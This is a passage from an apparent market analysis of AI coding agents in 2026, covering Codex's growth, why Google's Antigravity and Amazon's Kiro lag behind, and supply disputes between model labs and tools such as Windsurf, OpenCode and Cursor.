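| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex |
| Later in April | 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
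| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | 20 million | Probably both |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The April figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*, and the June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). OpenAI announced the September figure at DevDay, its annual developer conference, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

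ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, is an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. Someone who uses it to tidy a spreadsheet counts as one user, just like a developer who runs Codex all day. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI also did not explain in July what a person had to do to count as active, or over what period. In August the head of Codex attributed all 20 million users to Codex, but 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) notes that CNBC obtained internal figures showing about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together.

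The June figure is therefore the last clear count of Codex users. About 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, which leaves at most about 4 million developers. The number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 35 million users in September wrote software.

*OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that all of these usage data come from OpenAI. The company also had a motive to publish good numbers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) describes the June announcement as an attempt to win back attention from Claude while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. JetBrains' survey offers a rough independent check. If 4 million developers were 16% of the world's professional developers,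 there would be 25 million in total, which is plausible, so the June figure is probably about right.

Downloads would be a poor substitute for user counts. Amplifying recorded 130.5 million npm downloads of Codex in its peak week, around the start of May, compared with a weekly average of 15.7 million in August. It attributes the spike to automated traffic.

### A famous company with a little-known product

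ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, many of them programmers, but its fame had done little to make developers aware of Codex, which had a different name. In January 2026 only 27% of developers had heard of Codex, while 69% had heard of Cursor, a start-up's product.

By mid-2026, awareness of Codex had risen to 65%. We can estimate how much this contributed by splitting use into two parts:

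share who use it = share who have heard of it × share of those who use it.

In January, about 11% of the developers who knew of Codex used it at work (3% out of 27%). By mid-year, about 25% did (16% out of 65%). Awareness grew by a factor of 2.4 and the rate of use among those aware of Codex by a factor of 2.2, which together account for the fivefold increase in use. If only awareness had grown, about 7% of developers would have used Codex at work by mid-year. These estimates are approximate because JetBrains rounded the 3%, but the two factors seem to have contributed about equally.

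OpenAI's fame probably made Codex easier to promote once the company decided to do so, and it spent heavily on advertising. But awareness alone was not enough, and developers also had to find the product worth using. Google's Antigravity became much better known over the same period without gaining any share.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI launched the Codex Mac app on February 2. LatestLY reports more than a million downloads in the first week and initial weekly user growth of 60%. Johnston and colleagues' chart of Codex's growth marks the app's launch at the same point as the opening of Codex to ChatGPT's free and low-priced Go plans. OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex that month. Given the timing, this combination probably increased use, but the dates aren't enough to separate the effect of the app from that of the free access or the better model.

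Including Codex in plans people already had was not enough to get most of them to use it. Johnston and colleagues found that, among people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to mid-June, fewer than 1% of those on individual plans and 17.3% of those on business plans had used Codex. The low share on individual plans is unsurprising, since most ChatGPT users do not write software.

At companies that paid for one of OpenAI's business plans, Codex produced 88.3% of the text and code that engineers got from the two products, measured in tokens. But when Johnston and colleagues calculated the share for each engineer, the average was only 26.8%. A minority used Codex very heavily, and most used it little or not at all. Some companies may not have turned Codex on, and some engineers probably preferred Claude Code.

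After February, Codex grew unevenly. It went from 3 million to 4 million users in two weeks in April, around the time of an update that let it operate other programs on the computer. It then took about six weeks to reach 5 million.

The largest jump came after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 model, launched ChatGPT Work and merged the Codex app into ChatGPT on 9 July. The combined user count rose from 6 million on 12 July to 10 million nine days later. In *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, 鲍 considers ChatGPT Work the main cause. If so, the jump is weak evidence that developers were moving to Codex.

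OpenAI also made its usage limits much more generous. When the count reached 6 million, it removed the five-hour limit from the Plus, Business and Pro plans, and it reset everyone's allowance at later milestones. The count had already begun to rise before the five-hour limit was removed, so the removal cannot have started the surge, though it may have kept it going. In September OpenAI halved allowances, according to a complaint in 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). If developers keep using Codex as much as before, the generous limits were probably not their main reason for choosing it.

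This growth soon strained OpenAI's computers. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours of the July launch, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI made its models run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. A company with ChatGPT's reach can attract users much faster than it can build data centres, so computing power may limit how quickly it catches up.

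Problems at competing products may also have helped. GitHub paused new sign-ups for individual Copilot plans in April, when Codex was growing quickly, and began charging by use in June. The timing fits, but we don't know how many of the people GitHub turned away chose Codex. Outages at other companies could have had the same effect, but this is conjecture without figures linking a particular outage to a rise in Codex use.

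### Why OpenAI published its harness

OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read and reuse the code, even in a competing product. At DevDay in September 2026, OpenAI also released the harness behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and its always-on personal agents, Dots, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, kept Claude Code's source private until it leaked.

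Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a company that open-sources its harness is betting that its advantage lies in its model, speed of development, ecosystem and distribution. The bet is sensible if strong models solve about as many problems in one good harness as in another, as the tests by Liu and Han suggest. OpenAI kept the parts that are hard to replace, including the weights of its leading models and its computing capacity.

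OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the open harness, so a competitor that copied the code would get a harness particularly suited to OpenAI's model. But the competitor could train its own model to work with the same code, so publishing it gives away something useful.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was behind. Publishing a harness may help competitors catch up, but a late entrant has less to lose from that than a leader does, and it can gain from outside programmers who find faults or build on its work. That could explain the decision in April 2025, but it is less convincing for the release in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents had more than 35 million users.

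OpenAI's other announcements at DevDay suggest that it sees the ChatGPT account as its main advantage. Subscribers can now spend their plan's allowance inside products from 16 partner companies. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes the aim as making ChatGPT an operating system for work that other companies can build on. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) promotes ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to developers as a potential audience. If someone prefers a partner's coding tool but pays for the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI loses a user of its own interface but keeps the subscription.

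Making the Codex terminal agent open source did not attract many users by itself. The agent had been open source for nine months when JetBrains ran its January survey, but few developers were using Codex.

### Where the new users came from

JetBrains' surveys give each product's share but don't follow individual developers, so they can't show directly who switched to Codex. The totals still rule out some explanations. Between January and mid-2026, Claude Code gained 21 percentage points and Codex gained 13, a total of 34. Copilot lost 8, Cursor lost 6 and JetBrains' own agents lost 2, a total of 16.

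The combined share of these five products rose by 18 points, so switching among them cannot explain all of the growth. The increase must have come from people who added another product, had previously used none of the five, or left a product outside this group. Some former Copilot and Cursor users very likely moved to Codex, but these totals are also consistent with all of them having moved to Claude Code.

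People new to coding agents were probably an important source of Codex's new users during those months, but few remain, since 90% of professional developers used agents at least weekly by mid-2026. To keep growing among developers, Codex will increasingly have to take work from other agents, even if people keep those agents installed.

Claude Code did not lose users overall in the first half of the year, though Codex may have slowed its growth. A later comparison suggests this. TickerTrends, a data-tracking service cited in 虎嗅's August article, reported growth of 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Claude Code over the four weeks to 10 August. Because Codex started from a smaller base, applying those rates to the mid-2026 shares gives a narrower gap, with Codex gaining 3.3 percentage points and Claude Code 2.0. This calculation is only illustrative, because TickerTrends and JetBrains may not measure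 the same thing.

### How secure Claude Code's lead is

Codex's user base grew faster in proportion than Claude Code's in the first half of 2026, but the gap between them still widened. Claude Code had six times as many users at work as Codex in January and 2.4 times as many by mid-year, while its lead grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. Claude Code's revenue run rate also rose more than fivefold between February and June, to over $14 billion, according to an August article in 虎嗅. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's models on some tests by then, so Claude Code kept its lead for at least a few months against a rival with a comparable model.

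Anthropic acted as though it could lose those customers. 董 reports that within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users in July, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is also consistent with stronger competition from OpenAI.

Claude Code's lead therefore seems to depend heavily on Anthropic's models staying the best or close to it. OpenAI's position is no more secure. By late September, 爱范儿 described OpenAI as under pressure from Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, less than three months after GPT-5.6 had helped bring in millions of users.

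## Google and Amazon: large resources, smaller shares

Google and Amazon had more money than OpenAI and were selling coding assistants before the current Codex existed, yet neither has come close to leading the market. In mid-2026, 6% of developers used Google's Antigravity, and JetBrains' figures for the main coding agents don't include any Amazon product.

| Year | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
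| 2022 | – | CodeWhisperer (preview), which completed lines of code |
| 2023 | Project IDX, an editor in the browser | CodeWhisperer (general release) |
| 2024 | Gemini Code Assist, which works inside other companies' editors | Q Developer, which absorbed CodeWhisperer and added chat and agents |
| 2025 | Firebase Studio, for building apps in the browser; Jules, a remote agent; Gemini CLI, a terminal agent; Antigravity, an editor | Kiro, an editor with agents |
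| 2026 | Antigravity 2.0, with a new terminal agent in place of Gemini CLI | Kiro takes over from Q Developer |

### Antigravity, four months after the Windsurf deal

In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire the founders and some other staff of the start-up Windsurf and license its technology. Google launched Antigravity about four months later, on 18 November, together with its Gemini 3 Pro model.

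Google saved time by basing its Antigravity editor on existing software. In his launch-week talk, *Defying Gravity* (2025), Kevin Hou, who leads product engineering for Antigravity and previously worked at Windsurf, described the editor as a fork (a modified copy) of Visual Studio Code. But Google's announcement mentioned neither Visual Studio Code nor Windsurf, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Google's Antigravity IDE Sparks Forking Debate* (2025).

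Antigravity also seems to contain some of Windsurf's code. HackerNoon's *Gemini 3 arrives as Google pushes beyond autocomplete* reports that one developer found a command for searching "files edited by Cascade", the name of Windsurf's agent. Gergely Orosz later called the first version of Antigravity "pretty much a clone of Windsurf" (*The Pulse*, 2026). Nobody outside Google can measure how much of the code Google reused, but four months would have been very little time to build such an editor from scratch.

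Antigravity did have some new features. A separate window, the Agent Manager, lets a developer supervise several agents at once. An agent can also operate Chrome, so after fixing the online shop's double charge, it could press the payment button twice and record the result on video. Agents also produce plans and reports, called artifacts, which the developer can comment on while the agent is still working.

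Owning the model helped Google with artifacts. Hou's team had access to Gemini 3 a couple of months before its release. Early versions of the model handled artifacts badly because nothing in its training resembled them, but Google's researchers had improved this by the launch.

Early reviewers found Antigravity interesting but not clearly better than its rivals. On launch day, Willison (2025) wrote in *Google Antigravity* that it looked at first like another copy of Cursor but had some interesting new ideas. His first test failed with an error because Google's model was overloaded, and Hou confirmed that the service had run out of capacity. In Visual Studio Magazine's *What a Difference a VS Code Fork Makes* (2026), a reviewer tried Antigravity, Cursor and Windsurf and found that they had little in common beyond being built on VS Code, and differed in how much they left to the agent.

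Google quickly released a product that reviewers took seriously, but developers who were happy with Cursor or Claude Code had little reason to switch.

### Well known but little used

In January 2026, 29% of developers had heard of Antigravity and 6% used it at work, so about 21% of those who had heard of it used it. By mid-year, 47% had heard of it but still only 6% used it at work, so the rate had fallen to about 13%. Over the same period, the rate for Codex rose from 11% to 25%. If Antigravity had kept its January rate, nearly 10% of developers would have been using it at work by mid-year.

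Google's publicity may have reached many developers who never tried the product, or new users may have replaced some early ones who left. JetBrains' data can't show which happened, but in May Google gave existing users good reasons to leave.

That month Google launched Antigravity 2.0, a separate program for managing agents that looked much like the Codex desktop app. The old editor remained available as Antigravity IDE. When Orosz updated his copy, he had two Antigravity programs and no editor. Other users complained about bugs and about using up the daily allowance of a $100-a-month subscription within minutes.

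Google also began replacing the open-source Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI. Developers who wanted to use its newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in a terminal had to switch, but Google gave them no way to transfer their settings. The new program also did not support the shared standard that Gemini CLI used to connect to JetBrains' editors. After this, Orosz expected most users of Gemini CLI and Antigravity to try other companies' products. JetBrains' survey ran from May to July, so it is too early to tell how many left for good.

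Antigravity did better in India, where JetBrains found that use rose from 10% in January to 15% by mid-year, about level with Cursor in third place. Because its worldwide share did not change, use elsewhere may have fallen. If India had 15% of the world's developers, Antigravity's share in all other countries would have fallen from about 5.3% to 4.4%. Rounding and differences between the two surveys could explain a drop that small, but there is no sign of growth outside India.

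JetBrains doesn't explain Antigravity's popularity in India. Price is a plausible reason, since a subscription in dollars costs more relative to a typical salary there. In October 2025, Google and the Indian mobile operator Jio began giving eligible Jio customers 18 months of a paid Gemini plan for free. If that offer helped, Google would have gained users through distribution, but to tell, we would need to know how many of the Indian users pay for Antigravity themselves.

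### Amazon's bet on written specifications

Amazon previewed CodeWhisperer in June 2022, the same month GitHub began charging for Copilot, and later made CodeWhisperer free for individuals. Amazon had a huge number of cloud customers to offer it to, but a company's choice of cloud has little to do with which editor its developers use, so Amazon's distribution was probably less useful here than Microsoft's.

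Amazon released a more distinctive product, Kiro, in July 2025. Its central idea is that the developer and the agent should agree on a written specification before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Harris, 2025) describes a sequence of requirements, design and tasks.

For the online shop, one requirement might be that the shop charges the card only once, even if a customer presses the payment button repeatedly for the same order. The design might give each order a payment number that the server checks before charging. Kiro would then divide the work into tasks, such as changing the server and adding tests. The developer can correct each document before the agent continues. Harris also covers property tests, which check a general rule against many generated cases. Here they could simulate two, five or fifty presses at different intervals.

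Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, compares this approach to the high-level programming languages of the 1950s and 1960s, which freed programmers from the details of each machine (*Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*). According to HackerNoon's *‘From vibe coding to viable code’*, AWS presented Kiro as an answer to "vibe coding", in which people accept generated code with little checking, and as a way to turn a prototype into a finished product.

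The approach makes sense for large changes, because correcting one sentence in a specification takes much less work than correcting hundreds of lines of code based on a misunderstanding. For a small fix, reading three documents may take longer than making the change by hand.

Kiro's approach is also easy to copy, since a specification is only text that the harness prompts a model to write. GitHub's Copilot Workspace was planning changes before editing code more than a year before Kiro launched, and Antigravity was writing implementation plans four months after the launch. Even if written specifications are the best way to work with agents, they would not give Amazon a lasting lead.

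Few figures are available for Kiro's use outside Amazon. In May 2026 Amazon said that 83% of its engineers used Kiro (Tangermann, *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*). That figure is weak evidence of Kiro's appeal, because Amazon had spent the previous six months steering its engineers towards it.

### What the companies' own engineers wanted

In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers that it would keep supporting the outside tools they already used but did not plan to add more. It also told them that it used employees' feedback to improve its products (Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025)). Engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code on code that runs live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*.

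Villpress, citing Business Insider, reports that nearly 1,500 Amazon employees endorsed a request to approve Claude Code. AWS sells Claude to other companies, and one employee pointed out that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

In May 2026, Amazon relented and made Claude Code available to employees, with Codex to follow a week later. It ran both on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. In October, it revised its job guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses.

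Orosz (2026) reports in another issue of *The Pulse* that Amazon had barred rival tools to improve Kiro. This is a reasonable strategy for a product with few users, since tens of thousands of engineers can report many faults. But engineers who don't use competing products are less likely to notice what Kiro lacks, and they can't show their dissatisfaction by switching.

Google similarly barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex on security grounds but allowed exceptions. The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) cites three former employees who said that some teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used Claude Code, including people working on Gemini. Those teams knew Gemini well and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their choice is stronger evidence than general complaints from staff.

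In September 2026 Google gave more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5, with quotas, while keeping Gemini as the default (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*). The engineers use Claude through Antigravity, Google's own harness, so they can replace the model but not the harness. This suggests that Google considered the model the weaker part. It may also have wanted to control where its code went and keep the records of how its engineers worked.

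Google's engineers use AI a great deal. The company said in February that AI wrote about half of its new code, and at its spring cloud conference it put the share at 75%. But Google also considered AI use in performance reviews and ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, an internal coding tool, so these figures are weak evidence of what engineers would choose freely.

Google's large engineering staff is also less useful for training than it might seem. Its internal code looks very different from the public code usually used to train coding models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that Google trains some models on this internal code but can't release them. These models can still speed up work inside the company, which may indirectly help later public models.

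### Whether weaker models explain the results

The timing of Antigravity's growth fits this explanation fairly well. When Google launched the product, Gemini 3 appeared to beat its rivals on a range of tests, and Antigravity reached 6% of developers within about two months. Its share stopped growing after Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models.

Google's leaders clearly thought their models were behind. By April DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, partly because Google's researchers considered Anthropic's coding tools better. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, wrote in a memo that the company must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". By the end of June Google was turning the short-term group into a formal team with a wider task (The Information).

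Many people had expected Google to release a new Gemini Pro at its developer conference in May, but by summer the model was months late because its coding fell short of internal goals, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google had tried changing the model's training data, with disappointing results. Customers had to use the smaller Flash model instead. Flash suited the design company Figma, but the head of the education company Platzi found it slower and more expensive than its predecessor, and his team moved to Anthropic.

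Antigravity also offered Claude, which suggests that a weak model wasn't the only reason for its smaller share. In May, users could choose Opus 4.6 but not the newer 4.7.

That explanation fails for Amazon. Kiro ran on Anthropic's Claude models from its launch, so Amazon could offer much the same intelligence as Cursor and Copilot, but Kiro still did not become popular. LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS was trying to prove that Kiro's harness was at least as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Even if AWS succeeds, it may not attract many customers, since Liu and Han found that the choice of harness makes little difference to what the strongest models can solve.

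Gemini 4 should be a better test of whether Google's models have held it back. Google unveiled it on 30 September 2026 with impressive scores. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model did less well in real use, which Google disputed. We have found no figures for Antigravity's use since then. If Antigravity's share rises well above 6% in the next surveys, the model was probably the main obstacle, but if Gemini 4 proves strong and the share stays where it was, Google's other problems must have mattered more.

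### Too many products, or too many managers

By April 2026 Google had spread its coding features across about half a dozen products. Five parts of the company were working on AI coding in different ways: DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and Android. Kathy Korevec, who had run Google's coding agent Jules, left for OpenAI that month. She described parallel tools at Google and "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways".

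When a company's products overlap, they divide its users and can look weaker than they are. In Orosz's survey, around 10% of respondents used Antigravity and around 10% used Gemini CLI, so the two together reached between 10% and 20%, depending on how many people used both. A single product might have received more attention from reviewers and more feedback per feature, but even 20% would have been far behind Claude Code.

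Having several products isn't necessarily a problem. Codex comes in several forms that share a name and a ChatGPT account, whereas Google's products had different names and came from teams that competed with each other. Having several products can also help a company by giving it more chances to find one that works, if it then concentrates on that one without driving away users of the others.

Google did try to concentrate on Antigravity. After the May launch it still had an app, an editor, a terminal agent and a software kit (Google), but all four were named Antigravity. The benefits may take time to appear, but the change caused problems for Gemini CLI's users immediately. Google also has a reputation for closing products. Within days of Antigravity's launch, some developers asked how long it would last, and a company choosing a tool to use for years may well ask the same question.

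Organisational delay is harder to test as an explanation. Google was not slow to release Antigravity, and Amazon's Kiro came out five months after the Claude Code preview and three months after the first Codex CLI. Codex also recovered from a slow start. A late release therefore can't be the main reason for either company's small share.

The important delays probably came later, when Google had to improve its products and choose between them. Former employees told Bloomberg that competing groups had slowed Brin's efforts, and that some senior engineers thought people should still write important code by hand. Engineers who wanted to use AI often ran into limits on computing power because other teams needed it too. Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, argued that uniting the products was a good start but that Google needed to rethink its incentives and management more broadly.

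Much of this account comes from anonymous or former employees, and people who leave a company often think it is badly run. But the dates support parts of it. Google set out in April to unite its internal tools, had to reorganise its new coding team by June, and was still waiting for its main model in the summer. Meanwhile, Claude Code's share more than doubled. Google seems to have reacted within months, but in this market a delay of a few months can lose a company many potential customers.

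### Earning money from a competitor's success

Amazon can make money from coding agents even if nobody uses Kiro. It sells Claude through Bedrock, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns a stake in the company, having invested $8 billion by early 2026. Google has also invested billions in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud.

Amazon has less incentive than an independent start-up to stop customers from leaving its coding assistant, Kiro, for Claude on its cloud service, Bedrock, because it earns money from both. Amazon doesn't publish its terms, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a company spends $100 on coding with Claude. If it buys Kiro, Amazon might pay Anthropic $60 for the model and keep $40. If it buys Claude through Bedrock, Amazon might keep $20. Amazon would therefore lose $20 when a customer switched from Kiro to Bedrock, while a start-up with the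 same costs as Kiro would lose the whole $40. Amazon would also still have the customer's other cloud business.

If almost half of Anthropic's revenue still came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, customers spent about $8 billion on its products through their clouds that quarter. Most of that presumably went to Anthropic, but even a modest commission would be more than many software companies earn. When Amazon let its own staff use Claude Code and Codex, it ran both on Bedrock, so even this concession to competing tools helped promote the service.

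A weak coding product therefore doesn't mean a weak business, and Amazon can probably tolerate one more easily than Cursor could. But Amazon and Google still seem to have cared about winning. Google spent $2.4 billion on the Windsurf deal, and Amazon accepted months of complaints from its engineers to improve Kiro. Microsoft also earns from its cloud whichever model customers choose, yet 21% of developers still used Copilot in mid-2026.

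Google also has a reason to compete that cloud revenue doesn't address. Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself, and a good coding agent could take over much of the work of building the next Gemini. Investors also seem to care, since shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 3% on news that Gemini Pro was delayed. Having less need to win therefore explains fairly well why Amazon could accept Kiro's position, but it is a poor explanation for Google, which tried hard to catch up and had not done so by mid-2026.

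## When the model supplier is also a competitor: Windsurf, Cursor and OpenCode

Amazon and Google can profit from another company's coding assistant because that company buys their cloud services. An independent toolmaker such as Cursor is in a weaker position because it buys its most important component, the model, from companies that compete for its customers. A supplier can refuse to sell the model to a competitor, or sell it only on worse terms, which economists call foreclosure. It can also price its own assistant so low that a company paying for the model cannot match the price. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude twice, and OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

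### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, which made a code editor much like Cursor, relied on Claude for some of its features. In spring 2025 news got out that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 that May, Windsurf did not get direct access, although Cursor, Devin and Copilot apparently did, according to The American Bazaar. In early June, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

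Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. VentureBeat reports that he gave Cursor as an example.

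The shortage of computing power may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf lost its supply and Cursor did not. The way the dispute ended also suggests that the reason was Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI. OpenAI's bid failed, and on 14 July Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, announced that it was buying Windsurf. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic is unlikely to have found enough computing power in that time. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code under its new owner, so protecting Claude Code was probably not Anthropic's main aim.

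Windsurf used several stopgaps, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its new owner, Cognition. It bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough to meet demand, so it removed the affected models from free and trial accounts unless users supplied their own key (a code that charges the model's use to the user's own Anthropic account). It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* adds that users could switch to a discounted OpenAI model or Windsurf's own free SWE-1 models.

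These measures kept the product running. In July Windsurf had hundreds of thousands of daily users and $82 million in annualised sales, and its revenue from large companies was doubling every quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The figures came from Cognition's chief executive, who had just agreed to buy the company. They also cover only about six weeks after the cut-off, too short a time for many business contracts to expire.

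### How Google and Cognition divided the company

OpenAI's period of exclusive negotiation with Windsurf expired, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2025). According to The Decoder, the deal reportedly failed because of Microsoft's extensive rights to share OpenAI's technology. Nothing suggests that losing Claude caused the failure, since OpenAI had its own models to put into the editor.

Google's deal for Windsurf's founders and technology followed on 11 July. Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology and hire the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of their colleagues, but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could go on selling the same product. Cognition then bought the product, the brand and the remaining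 business, and took on most of the staff, for an undisclosed price. Jeff Wang, by then Windsurf's interim chief executive, said in the video announcing the acquisition that "we're friends with Anthropic again".

Google paid about 29 times Windsurf's annualised sales without getting its customers. It seems to have valued the team and its knowledge, which it could use with its own model, much more than the users. Windsurf's customers were more useful to Cognition, which had an agent but no editor of its own to put it in.

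### Claude subscriptions in OpenCode

Developers can pay for Claude in two ways. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and usage limits. The API, the interface that other programs use to call the model, has a published price for every token. Subscriptions are much cheaper for heavy users. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) calculated what a month of his own use would have cost at API prices: $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex. He had paid $100 for each.

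OpenCode, the open-source agent, had let people sign in with a Claude subscription and get the discount without using Claude Code. Its requests appeared to Anthropic's servers to come from Claude Code, and in January 2026 Anthropic began to block them. OpenCode's users could still choose Claude, but they had to pay the API price, which would have been about twelve times the subscription price for someone with Willison's habits.

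An Anthropic engineer said that these tools broke the company's terms and sent unusual traffic without the normal diagnostic records, which made users' problems hard to trace. There is also a good commercial argument for the restriction, since a flat fee works only if light users make up for heavy ones, and a tool that runs agents around the clock could upset that balance. But heavy users of Claude Code can upset it too, and Liu and Han later found almost no difference in cost between the two harnesses when they tested them with the strongest Claude model. Anthropic's wish to keep the discount for its own product probably mattered at least as much as the technical problems.

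OpenAI, by contrast, was working with OpenCode within days to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions there, and by September it had extended the idea to 16 partner companies. Few developers used Codex at the time, so OpenAI had little to lose if people preferred another interface, and it could gain subscribers from Anthropic. OpenCode survived the restriction, and 7% of developers were using it by the middle of the year.

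### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI laboratory, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

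OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor because of a change-of-control clause, which allows one side to withdraw if the other gets a new owner. Such clauses protect a supplier from being bound to a company it would never have agreed to serve. OpenAI had to use the clause soon after the sale or lose the right to do so. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models until November but would not get new ones, such as the forthcoming Astra.

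Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. But Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. Within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, because it had agreed to pay the company $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres.

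OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November, then dropped its plan to cut off Cursor on 2 December. A new agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, by then called Grok Build, and adds Astra and the rest of the GPT-6 family. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement also strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output.

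The settlement makes OpenAI's stated reason more credible. Better protections could have changed OpenAI's mind if it feared that SpaceX would train Grok on the output of OpenAI's models, but not if it mainly wanted to weaken a competitor to Codex. However, neither company has published the terms, and OpenAI may also have used the notice to get a better deal. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes the agreement as expanding access to Astra for developers and businesses, which suggests that OpenAI also wanted the sales.

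### When cutting off a rival pays

Refusing to supply a rival costs the supplier money straight away, because it loses a customer. Foreclosure is profitable only if enough of the rival's users then move to the supplier's own product. Suppose a lab makes a profit of u on each user it reaches through an outside tool and o on each user of its own assistant. If a share d of the tool's users move to the lab's assistant, cutting off the tool pays when

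d × o > u.

Say 1,000 people use the lab's model in the outside tool, and the lab makes $12 a month on each, for a total of $12,000. It makes $30 a month on each user of its own assistant. If the lab withdraws its model from the tool and 500 of those people move to its assistant, it makes $15,000. If only 300 move and the rest choose another model in the same tool, it makes $9,000, which is less than before. The lab breaks even if 400 people, or 40%, move. It might accept making less at first if it expected the tool to become a more dangerous rival later.

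If the lab doesn't have enough computing power to serve all its customers, it loses almost no revenue by refusing to supply the tool, because it can immediately sell the freed capacity to someone else. Kaplan's two reasons for cutting off Windsurf are therefore connected, because the shortage meant Anthropic lost little revenue by turning away a customer it no longer wanted.

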